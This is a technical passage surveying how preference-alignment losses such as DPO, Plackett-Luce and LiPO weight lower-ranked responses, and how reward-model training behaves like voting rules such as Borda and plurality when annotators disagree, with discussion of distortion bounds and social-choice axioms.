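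Some newer methods never use the lower ranks. *STAIF* (2026), which trains models to follow complex instructions, treats one response as the winner and leaves the others unranked. Its loss is the first-choice loss with DPO scores.

A more recent result supports using longer rankings. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, also used five responses per prompt and a Skywork reward model. As they increased the number of ranked responses, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got better at both reproducing the whole order and identifying the best response. But the longer rankings also contained more responses, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of the order.

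Haldar and colleagues compared ordinary DPO on pairs with the Plackett-Luce version, which trains on full rankings, using the same number of training steps. They measured how well the order of the trained model's probabilities correlated with the target ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The Plackett-Luce version did better on all three models tested, but only slightly: 0.113 against 0.100, 0.047 against 0.042, and 0.453 against 0.448. The data also suited full rankings unusually well, because the researchers kept only rankings in which neighbouring responses had clearly different scores, which removed the near-ties that make lower ranks hardest to trust.

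The paper's method, f-RPO, did much better than either. It treats each response partly as a winner over those ranked below it and partly as a loser to those ranked above it. With five responses, the formula divides the weight as follows.

| Rank | Share of the weight on winners | Share of the weight on losers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 4% |
| 3 | 20% | 13% |
| 4 | 10% | 29% |
| 5 | 0% | 54% |

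The middle response is pulled in both directions, while the best and worst are each pulled strongly in one. This differs sharply from a weight that falls steadily with rank. On AlpacaEval, one version of f-RPO beat the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model 81% of the time, compared with 57% for the Plackett-Luce version of DPO. But f-RPO also replaces the logarithmic loss with other curves, and Haldar and colleagues don't test the rank weights separately, so the weights may not explain the gap.

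### LiPO and weights that depend on rank

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, tested rank weights more directly. Their method uses the all-pairs loss but multiplies each pair's term by a lambda weight,

$$\Delta_{ij} = \left|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\right| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|.$$

Here $\psi_i$ is a quality label between 0 and 1, and $\tau_i$ is the response's position in the language model's current ranking. As in LambdaRank, one factor depends on the difference in quality and the other on the difference in position.

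Liu, Qin and colleagues set $\psi_i$, the label for response $i$, to the average probability that it beats each response in its set, counting a half for the comparison with itself. For A, B, C and D in the running example, the labels are 0.77, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.23. If the language model ranks them in the right order, the three pairs that include A get 85% of the total weight. The C and D pair gets under 2%, compared with 17% when all pairs count equally. But if the language model ranks D first, the weight on the C and D pair becomes about eight times as large. So the loss gives little weight to the order of poor responses until the model ranks one of them too high, which is the worst error in the table at the start of this section.

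In the main experiments, a language model with 770 million parameters wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a reward model trained on human comparisons supplied the labels. The prompts came from two datasets, one of Reddit posts to summarise and one of Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. A third experiment used human rankings of three responses per prompt from the OpenAssistant dataset. The next table shows how often another language model, PaLM 2, preferred the trained model's output to a reference response.

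| Loss | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogues | OpenAssistant (human rankings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weights | 67.1% | 44.8% | 25.5% |
| Plackett-Luce | 67.1% | 43.3% | 23.5% |
| All pairs, lambda weights | 68.3% | 47.9% | 27.1% |

The 95% confidence intervals in the first two columns are about ±1 point, so the improvement is clear on the dialogues but uncertain on the summaries. The result for summaries was stronger with human judges, who chose the output of the model trained with lambda weights as the best of the three 40% of the time, compared with 19% for equal weights and 16% for Plackett-Luce.

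To find out what made the weights work, Liu, Qin and colleagues held each factor constant in turn. Weights based only on position or only on quality did worse than weights that combined them. When they varied the number of summaries per prompt, most losses did better with more than two, but only the lambda-weighted loss kept improving reliably as the lists grew. That makes sense if comparisons between poor responses outweigh more useful ones, since only a quarter of the pairs in a list of eight include the best response.

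Because a reward model made these rankings, the advantage of lambda weights isn't evidence that people get careless at the bottom. One explanation is that a small model can't fit every comparison, so it helps to give more weight to the ones that matter most. Results from a larger, 11-billion-parameter language model give this idea mixed support. The advantage over equal weights shrank from 3.1 points to 1.0 on the dialogues but rose from 1.2 to 1.4 on the summaries.

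The OpenAssistant column is more relevant to human annotators. With three responses and no quality labels, $\psi$ depends only on rank, and the order of the two lower-ranked responses gets about 8% of the weight once the model agrees with the annotator. This weighting is close to truncation, and it did slightly better than equal weighting, but the difference between 27.1% and 25.5% is only about two and a half of the 155 test prompts.

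Tang and Feng's results suggest that the choice of loss can matter more than the choice of ranks. When they split their top-two rankings into pairs and trained on them with DPO, the win rate on familiar prompts was 52%, against 64% for the Plackett-Luce loss on the same rankings and 62% for DPO on ordinary pairs. In *LiPO*, however, equally weighted pairs and Plackett-Luce gave similar results. A developer who switched from first choices to full rankings and changed the loss at the same time could easily attribute the effect to the wrong change.

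### Which response to reject

A common way to make preference pairs is to match the best response with the worst. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a technical report on the Ling language models, describes using this method with a reward model's scores for tasks with definite answers.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested this recipe with increasing numbers of responses. They used two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and generated between 5 and 200 responses per prompt. They scored the responses with a reward model, then trained with DPO on the highest-scoring response against the lowest. As the number of responses grew, AlpacaEval 2 results fluctuated or fell for three of the four models and rose slightly before falling for the fourth, even though the preferred responses should have been better.

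Xiao and colleagues then picked seven points in each prompt's distribution of scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. These points form 21 possible pairs, and the researchers trained 84 models in total. The best winner was usually the maximum or the response two standard deviations above the mean, and the best loser was the response two standard deviations below the mean. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing the responses two standard deviations above and below the mean gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about three points higher than pairing the maximum with the minimum. Using a loser only one standard deviation below the winner gave a much lower win rate of 34.6%.

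The best contrast was still a very poor response. If scores are normally distributed, only about five of 200 responses fall more than two standard deviations below the mean. The worst is about 2.7 below, and responses that bad may be too easy to reject. Models trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses reached the lowest training loss but did worse on the test, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting.

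The problem probably doesn't affect human rankings of ordinary length. On average, the worst of four normally distributed responses is 1.0 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of nine is 1.5 below, so neither is as extreme as the losers that worked best in the experiment. Consistent with this, Xiao and colleagues recommend pairing the best response in the whole sample with the worst of five random ones. Performance then improves up to a point as the sample grows. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean, although under a normal distribution it would typically be only 1.2 below.

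The result also concerns which response makes the best training example, given a reward model's scores. It doesn't show that the lowest rank is unreliable or that a reward model shouldn't learn from it.

### From language models to reward models

DPO and reward models can respond differently to poor responses. A reward model can lower D's score without changing anything else it will be used for. In DPO, the score is a log probability ratio, so lowering D's score makes the language model less likely to write D, and the lost probability must go to other responses, which aren't necessarily good ones.

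The logarithm makes this worse. Cutting a rejected response's probability from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand improves the DPO score gap as much as making the chosen response ten times as likely. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) find in *Rethinking DPO* that rejected responses dominate the DPO loss, so training can fail to make the chosen response more likely. They limit the influence of the rejected response and report better results. Extra comparisons among poor responses could worsen this problem in DPO, but a reward model doesn't have it. So when truncation or lower weights work well in DPO, part of the benefit may not carry over to reward modelling.

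*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* tests this more directly by training reward models and then using them for reinforcement learning. A simulated robot arm had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. After each attempt, GPT-5.6 Luna was given four groups of images from the robot's attempts and ranked the images within each group by progress on the task. The groups had two, three, four or five images. The next table gives the percentage of successful final attempts, averaged over five runs.

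| Images per group and loss | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, Bradley-Terry | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| 3, all pairs | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| 3, Plackett-Luce | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| 4, all pairs | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| 4, Plackett-Luce | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| 5, all pairs | 89 | 47 | 7 |
| 5, Plackett-Luce | 81 | 54 | 26 |

Four groups of five images contain 40 pairs, ten times as many as four groups of two, but longer rankings gave no consistent improvement. The all-pairs and Plackett-Luce losses didn't differ significantly at any ranking length after correction for multiple comparisons. Standard errors were as large as 22 points, so the experiment could have missed substantial effects in either direction.

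Lower ranks should be most useful in reinforcement learning from scratch, since an untrained robot mostly fails. The groups were random samples from everything the robot had done, so the vision-language model must often have had to compare failures by how close they came to success. But no condition kept only the first choice from a larger group, so the results don't show whether these comparisons helped.

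### Testing reward models at the bottom of the range

The usual tests of reward models would not reveal much about the lower ranks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 1,865 prompts, in which most questions have one correct response and three wrong ones. A reward model passes if it gives the correct response the highest score. Random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time, and the best model in the paper's results averaged 84%.

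The test checks whether the right response outscores all three wrong ones. It doesn't distinguish between a nearly correct answer and a hopeless one, so a reward model can pass with the wrong responses in any order. In the running example, the test would catch a reward model that scored D above the right response, but not one that only swapped C and D.

One part of the test covers more of the range, using 102 questions that have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if every correct answer outscores every wrong one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. This penalises arbitrary preferences among good responses, but there is no equivalent penalty for arbitrary preferences among bad ones.

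RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-$N$ performance well, as its format would suggest. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses on seven other benchmarks, and the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the results was 0.87. They also ran reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. Low RewardBench 2 scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 led to similarly good language models.

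Malik and colleagues found that the worst failures occurred when the reward model and the language model being trained had different starting points. The language model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B, and reward models built from a different version often gave poor results despite high test scores. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned from a different mix of prompts. These failures can be explained without assuming that reinforcement learning needs the bottom of the range, which the test ignores. Malik and colleagues also cite evidence that reinforcement learning depends on how much a reward model's scores vary among a language model's own responses. Ordering the bottom responses well would contribute to that variation, but nobody in these experiments measured its effect separately.

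No published study seems to compare reward models trained on first choices, top-$k$ rankings and full rankings taken from the same human rankings. A developer with data like InstructGPT's could easily run this comparison. The three reward models would start from the same network and train on the same responses, including the unranked ones. The developer would need to tune the learning rate for each model, because adding stages to the Plackett-Luce loss also makes the updates larger.

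The test set should contain new human comparisons between pairs of good responses and between pairs of poor ones, with similar gaps in quality. If the lower ranks are informative, the reward model trained on full rankings should do better on the poor pairs. If noise in those ranks also distorts the rest of the scores, that model should do worse on the good pairs. Researchers can test whether either difference matters in use by using each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses, and then to train a weak language model in a short run of reinforcement learning.

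## When annotators disagree: rank weights as a voting rule

So far, we have treated a lower rank as evidence about a response's true score, and the dispute has been over how good that evidence is. This makes sense if annotators agree on what makes a response good and differ only in how well they recognise one. If they want different things, there may be no true score, and the weight on lower ranks helps decide which annotators' preferences the reward model favours.

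### Nine annotators and three responses

Suppose nine people rank the same three responses.

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

A positional scoring rule gives each response points according to its place in each annotator's ranking, then adds them up. The plurality rule gives one point for first place and nothing for any other. The Borda rule gives zero points for last place and one more for each place above it. With three responses, we can rescale any such rule to give 1 point for first place, $w$ for second and 0 for last, with $w$ between 0 and 1. Plurality is $w=0$ and Borda is $w=1/2$.

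A gets 4 points, B gets $2+7w$ and C gets $3+2w$. A wins if $w$ is below 2/7 (about 0.29), and B wins if $w$ is above that.

This can happen even if all nine annotators are careful. Five of them prefer B to A and six prefer B to C, so B is a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every rival head to head. A loses to both B and C, five to four each time. Plurality still picks A because the five people who rank it last split their first choices between B and C. Without the lower ranks, we couldn't tell that B is a compromise that nobody ranks last.

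Counting lower ranks can also overturn a majority. If three people rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, then A has most of the first choices. But A gets 3 points and B gets $2+3w$, so B wins whenever $w$ is above 1/3. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this kind of result as a known failure of the Borda rule. The result may be fair if the three people like B nearly as much as A, and poor if they strongly dislike B, but their rankings are the same in both cases.

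### Training losses as scoring rules

Reward model training starts out much like a voting rule that awards points by rank. When every response has the same score, the first update moves each score by an amount that depends only on the response's place in the ranking. With three responses, the Plackett-Luce loss moves the scores by 2/3, 1/6 and −5/6, from first place to last. If we rescale these numbers so that first place is worth 1 and last place 0, second place is worth $w = 2/3$. Giving stage 2 of the loss a weight of $v$ changes this to $2v/(2+v)$.

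The next table shows the results of applying several losses to the nine rankings. The last column gives the order of the responses after training, if each response has its own free score.

| Loss | Value of $w$ at the first update | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| First choice only | 0 | A, C, B |
| Plackett-Luce, stage weights 1 and 0.25 | 0.22 | A, B, C |
| Plackett-Luce, stage weights 1 and 0.5 | 0.40 | B, A, C |
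| All pairs | 0.50 | B, then A and C tied |
| Plackett-Luce, equal stage weights | 0.67 | B, C, A |

The winner changes when the stage-2 weight passes about 0.34. A developer who saw low dampening estimates like those from the Irish polls, and chose a weight of 0.25 to be safe, would have sided with the four annotators who like A. Disagreement can also produce low dampening estimates, so the developer might have made that choice even if the annotators ranked carefully.

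Converting first choices to pairs hides the problem further. The four people who chose A supply four pairs in which A beats B, and the two who chose B supply two in which B beats A. The three who chose C also prefer B to A, but they supply no pair that compares the two. A developer who downloads the finished pairs sees A beating B four to two, although five of the nine people prefer B to A.

### Why pairwise training follows the Borda rule

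The tie between A and C in the table reflects a general result. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to pooled pairwise choices from different people ranks the options by their Borda totals.

The fitted scores rank responses by Borda count because, at the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If it didn't, changing the response's score would reduce the loss. Responses with higher scores have more predicted wins, so the scores must follow the order of the actual win totals. A response's total wins over all pairs are its Borda points. In the example, B wins 11 of its 18 comparisons and A and C win 8 each, so B's fitted score is 0.45 higher than theirs.

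The theorem assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of sampling every pair, scores that can be set independently for each option, and a small penalty on large scores. Full rankings of one set of responses meet the sampling condition because each ranking contains every pair once. Real reward models can't set each score independently, because they must score similar responses similarly, so the Borda rule is only a guide to what they do.

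Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an option's Borda score is its average percentile in people's own preferences. How strongly people feel therefore affects the score only through how they rank the options. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of the students who give feedback come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The few who need the grant would benefit a great deal from reading about it, but the reward model learns to favour leaving it out.

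The Borda order matches the order of average utility when people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option. This condition fits random error better than it fits a group of students with a shared need.

Uneven sampling breaks the link with Borda. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gives an example with three responses, X, Y and Z. In it, 97% of people value Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0, while the other 3% value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. Each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with scores equal to five times these values. X beats Y in 71% of direct comparisons, but Y does slightly better against Z, winning 3.6% of the time compared with 3.2% for X, because the 3% almost always choose Y over Z.

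If nearly all the comparisons involve Z, the fitted reward model scores X and Y by how often each is preferred to Z, and puts Y slightly ahead. This does no harm if the language model can learn to write Z. But if Z is very unlikely under the starting model and the penalty keeps it that way, reinforcement learning will favor Y over X, even though Y is worth less than a sixth as much on average.

The Borda winner also depends on which other responses are in the set. Suppose the language model also wrote A′, a slightly worse copy of A, and all nine annotators rank it just below A. With four responses, the Borda totals are 17 for A, 16 for B, 13 for C and 8 for A′, so A now beats B, even though no annotator changed their ranking of A, B and C. This copy wouldn't affect a plurality vote, because nobody ranks it first, but a copy that some annotators preferred to A could take some of A's first-place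 votes and make A lose. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) cites work by Procaccia and colleagues that makes Bradley-Terry training robust to copies by reweighting the data.

### Weights as claims about error

All this assumes that the nine people want different things. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012; first presented in 2005) assumes instead that one option really is the best and that each vote is an independent, noisy guess about it. The paper examines which voting rules pick the option most likely to be the best, given the votes.

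Every positional scoring rule does so under some model of the noise. Let $s(r)$ be the points for place $r$, and suppose each voter puts the true best option in place $r$ with probability proportional to $2^{s(r)}$. If voter $j$ puts a given option in place $r_j$, the likelihood that this option is the best is proportional to

$$\prod_j 2^{s(r_j)} = 2^{\sum_j s(r_j)}.$$

The exponent is the option's total points, so the option with the most points is also the most likely to be best. Any base above 1 would work just as well as 2.

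A developer can use this in reverse. If annotators put the best of three responses first, second and third with probabilities $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, the right weight for second place is

$$w = \frac{\ln(q_2/q_3)}{\ln(q_1/q_3)}.$$

If annotators rank the best response first, second and last with probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, $w$ is 0.37, and B is the best guess from the nine rankings. If the probabilities are 60%, 22% and 18%, $w$ is 0.17, and A is the best guess. Plurality is right if annotators who miss the best response are equally likely to put it second or last. A developer could estimate these probabilities from prompts with a known best answer, but would need many prompts because a difference of a few percentage points can change the winner.

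Some well-known rules don't fit any such model. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to the next option on each ballot. Under this rule, two groups of voters can each elect the same option separately but elect a different one when they vote together. An estimate based on independent evidence can't do this, because if two sets of votes each favour an option, the combined set must favour it too.

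*Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) restates a theorem that a voting rule maximises total utility for some utility function if and only if it is the best estimate under some noise model. A weight of 0.37 for second place could therefore mean either that ranking second is weak evidence of being the best, or that people get 37% as much value from their second choice as from their first. Measuring annotators' errors on maths problems supports the first meaning, but it doesn't justify using the same weight for political questions, where the second meaning matters.

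### Votes with known answers

Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013), in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, tested voting rules on two tasks with known answers. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk earned ten cents for ranking four items, either sliding-tile puzzles by how few moves each needed or pictures by how few dots each contained. Mao and colleagues varied the difficulty by changing the number of moves or the difference in dots, and collected 3,200 rankings for each task. They combined the rankings of ten workers at a time.

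In simulations with standard noise models, plurality was consistently the worst rule for finding the best item, and Borda was among the best. With real people, Borda was consistently among the rules that made the most mistakes about the best item, while plurality was never the worst. Borda's disadvantage was statistically significant at several difficulty levels. But Borda recovered the whole order as well as a much more complicated statistical model did, and plurality did noticeably worse.

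The result for the best item could come from people ranking carelessly below the top, or from a mix of workers who solve the puzzles correctly and workers who guess. In the second case, the solvers put the best item first, and the guessers are equally likely to put it in any place. Among all the rankings, the best item is then equally likely to be second, third or fourth, so Conitzer and Sandholm's formula gives those places equal points, which is the plurality rule. The solvers' lower ranks are still accurate, which would explain why Borda does better on the whole order. Some workers did put in far more effort than others, and a few wrote code to solve the puzzles.

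This explains the dot pictures less well. Mao and colleagues chose that task because extra effort makes little difference, and they expected workers' errors to be similar. Some workers may still have hurried through for the ten cents.

Plurality's poor performance on whole orders still matters for a reward model, which also has to score responses that don't win. Each set also had about 20 rankings, far more than most prompts in a preference dataset get.

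### Careless and strategic rankings

Lower ranks can change the outcome, so mistakes in them can too. Under the Borda rule with points of 1, 1/2 and 0, B wins the nine-annotator example with 5.5 points. Suppose two of the people who like A best put C second without comparing it with B. C then wins with 5 points, against 4.5 for B and 4 for A, even though those two annotators like C least. Plurality would still pick A.

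Annotators could also do this on purpose. With $w=0.4$, B beats A by 4.8 points to 4. If A's four supporters list only their first choice, and unlisted responses get no points, B drops to 3.2 and A wins with 4, ahead of C's 3.8. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda rule is well known for rewarding false rankings, and that reward models trained on pooled comparisons have the same problem.

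Annotators can still gain by misreporting under plurality, which discards the lower ranks. The two people who like B best can claim to like C best. C then beats A by five votes to four, and they prefer C to A. To do this, they need to know roughly how the others will vote. A paid annotator who sees one prompt at a time usually doesn't know that, but an organised group giving feedback on a public chatbot might.

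### Ballots that stop early

Elections show what happens when voters leave lower ranks out. New York City lets voters rank up to five candidates and San Francisco up to ten, according to *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting* (2026), and many people rank fewer. Earlier work mostly studied how often top-$k$ ballots elect the same winner as full ballots. In *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) studied what kind of candidate benefits when voters leave ranks blank.

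One study used the Cooperative Election Survey, a survey of American political attitudes, to place simulated voters on a line from left to right. For each state and each model of voter behaviour, it simulated 100,000 elections with three or four candidates. When every voter ranked every candidate by distance, Condorcet methods elected candidates much closer to the median voter than instant-runoff voting did.

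In one model of truncated ballots, McCune and colleagues had voters rank only the candidates close to them, with the cut-off set so that about a third of ballots listed one name, as in real elections. Candidates near the centre then won much less often under Condorcet methods. With complete ballots, in four-candidate elections with a polarised Michigan electorate, the instant-runoff winner was on average 32% farther from the median voter than the Condorcet winner (another passage of the paper gives 41%). This difference disappeared with the truncated ballots, but some of it remained when voters instead stopped ranking at a random point.

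A compromise candidate depends on second and third places, so omitting those ranks mostly helps candidates with a strong base. This happens on a small scale in the nine-annotator example if A's supporters list only A. Their ballots no longer record that they prefer B to C, so C beats B by three to two among the ballots that compare them and becomes the Condorcet winner.

The contrast between the two truncation models applies to annotation as well, although the elections were simulated and people's opinions of chatbot answers don't lie on one line. Dropping lower ranks at random loses information, and dropping them because people dislike the remaining options also biases the result. A fixed $k$ avoids that kind of bias but still discards support for compromises below the cut-off.

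### How much value a missing rank can cost

Another approach measures how badly a voting rule can do in terms of voters' own utility. A rule's distortion is the highest possible ratio of the best option's average utility to that of the option the rule picks, given what voters reported. A distortion of 1 means the rule always picks the best option.

If each person has one unit of utility to divide among the three responses, consistently with their ranking, the distortion in the nine-annotator example is 4 for picking A, 5 for C and 7 for B. B does worst because the seven people who put it second may get nothing from it. By this standard A is the safest choice, even though it loses to both rivals head to head.

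Borodin, Halpern and colleagues (2022), in *Distortion in Voting with Top-t Preferences*, use the same assumption for voters who rank their top $t$ of $m$ options. If the rule must pick a single winner without using chance, the distortion grows with $m^2$. First choices alone already achieve this, and full rankings can improve it only by a constant factor. If the rule may pick at random, the best achievable distortion is on the order of

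$$\max\left(\sqrt{m},\ \frac{m}{t}\right).$$

With 100 options, ranking ten therefore gives the same kind of guarantee as ranking all 100. For nine responses, the formula gives three ranks, but it leaves out constant factors that could matter more than the formula at that size.

One rule that nearly reaches this bound picks an option uniformly at random half the time. Otherwise it picks an option with probability proportional to its points, where each vote gives $1/r$ points to the option in place $r$, down to place $t$, and none below. This would be an impractical way to choose a chatbot's answers, but the random half protects against the worst case, in which a very valuable option can't be identified from the votes.

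Lower ranks look more useful in metric distortion, which assumes that voters and options are points in a space and that voters prefer options closer to them. *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (2021) gives a rule with distortion of at most $6m/k+1$ when voters rank their top $k$ of $m$ options, and cites a proof that no deterministic rule can achieve a lower order than $m/k$. Each extra rank improves the guarantee because a voter's second and third choices help to locate them in the space. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) shows that it is hard to get good guarantees under both this assumption and the earlier one. Any deterministic rule with finite distortion under the earlier assumption has metric distortion of at least the order of $m-k+1$, which stays high until voters rank nearly every option.

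So the theory supports truncation if people's utilities can be almost anything, and longer rankings if people who agree about one response tend to agree about others. The second assumption is probably more accurate for style and tone than for divisive political questions. Judging a voting rule by its worst case is also a harsh test. Gölz and colleagues criticize the first kind of distortion because it favors plurality, which few voting theorists like, and is infinite for Borda.

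### Distortion in reward models

Gölz and colleagues get milder results by assuming that people choose with some randomness. Each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows their own Bradley-Terry model, in which β multiplies the utilities. We can then learn something about how strongly people prefer an option from how often they choose it.

Pooled comparisons can hide differences in average value. Let β be 5, and suppose 11% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.05. A then wins about half the time against each of the other responses, and they win half the time against each other. The pooled comparisons show almost no preference among the responses, even though A's average value is about 2.5 times that of any other.

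Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many responses. For β = 5, that is about 2.5. The Borda rule, and therefore standard reward model training with free scores, has a distortion of at most the square of this, or 6.4. With a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. If the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently, there may be no limit at all. The example with X, Y and Z shows how this starts.

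Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee, with or without the penalty. It searches for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture beats on average in head-to-head comparisons, and it does so without fitting scores. For the nine annotators, that means always answering with B.

The lower bound covers all methods only when each person makes a single comparison, which favours longer rankings. If people make several, a better method could detect that the same few people choose A every time. A full ranking contains this kind of pattern, but the all-pairs loss can't use it because it treats the pairs as if they came from different people. For two or more comparisons per person, Gölz and colleagues prove the bound only for rules, such as Borda and Nash learning, that rarely pick an option that loses to every rival.

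### Requirements that reward models fail

Voting theorists also judge rules by axioms, which are requirements that any reasonable rule should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) considers two. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's preferences on all pairs form a consistent order, the scores follow that order. In the nine-annotator example, the order is B, C, A. The all-pairs loss ties A with C, so it fails the second requirement, as Borda often does.

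Borda always satisfies Pareto optimality, but Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training can fail even that when the score is a linear function of fixed features. The cause is the features, since a linear model can't adjust one response's score without affecting others. (Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the proof, but say that correcting it still establishes the result.)

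Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a single annotator and a model whose coefficients have a limited total size. One response differs greatly from the other two on a feature the annotator cares about slightly. The other two are similar, but one is a little better on a second feature, which the annotator cares about a lot, and worse by the same amount on the first. The large difference dominates the loss, so under the limit the model gives the first feature the larger coefficient and ranks the similar pair in the wrong order. When many annotators disagree, the failure can occur without an explicit limit, because each side's votes penalise large gaps in the other side's favour.

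Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality, which can still fail with polynomials of any fixed degree and with neural networks of limited size. Better data helps more. For linear rewards, comparisons of equal length spread evenly over all directions in the feature space restore Pareto optimality under further assumptions, though majority consistency can still fail. This is relevant to truncation because dropping comparisons among the lower-ranked responses changes which directions the data cover. The loss of coverage could be serious if those responses differ in ways the best ones don't.

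Other remedies enforce the requirements directly. Ge and colleagues fill the places in the final order one at a time, giving priority to responses that win the most head-to-head comparisons. The order must respect unanimous preferences and be one that a linear score can produce. Nasipuri and colleagues let each response's score depart slightly from the linear formula and minimise the departures. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, the linear part of their model violated 16% fewer unanimous or majority preferences than ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

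Both methods need the majority preference for every pair, and Nash learning also needs the win rate. First choices alone don't provide this information, so a developer who wants to replace the Borda rule with a majority rule has to keep the lower ranks or collect separate comparisons.

### Keeping groups apart

A developer can check where annotators disagree before choosing a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested this on HH-RLHF, which mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. One version of their model attributed 11% of the variation in scores to missing information when trained on the helpfulness judgements, 23% on the harmlessness judgements, and 47% on both.

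They then scored each response by the bottom of its predicted range, so that a response had to do well by both standards. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, this kind of reward model scored the harmful response higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% for a standard one. The new model was two percentage points less accurate on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. The method resembles rewarding compromises with points for second place, but it uses the spread of scores instead.

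Unlike an election, a chatbot can also give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups that the developer specifies in advance and that may overlap. The method achieves Gölz and colleagues' best possible guarantee within every group at once, using one comparison per person. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 when everyone got the same mixture of coffees.

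If everyone in a group has the same favourite, any positional scoring rule with $w$ below 1 picks it, so the weight on lower ranks doesn't affect the winner. Splitting the nine annotators into such groups would mean giving A to four people, C to three and B to two. The developer would have to know in advance who belongs to which group, and would still need a rule for users who don't fit any of them.
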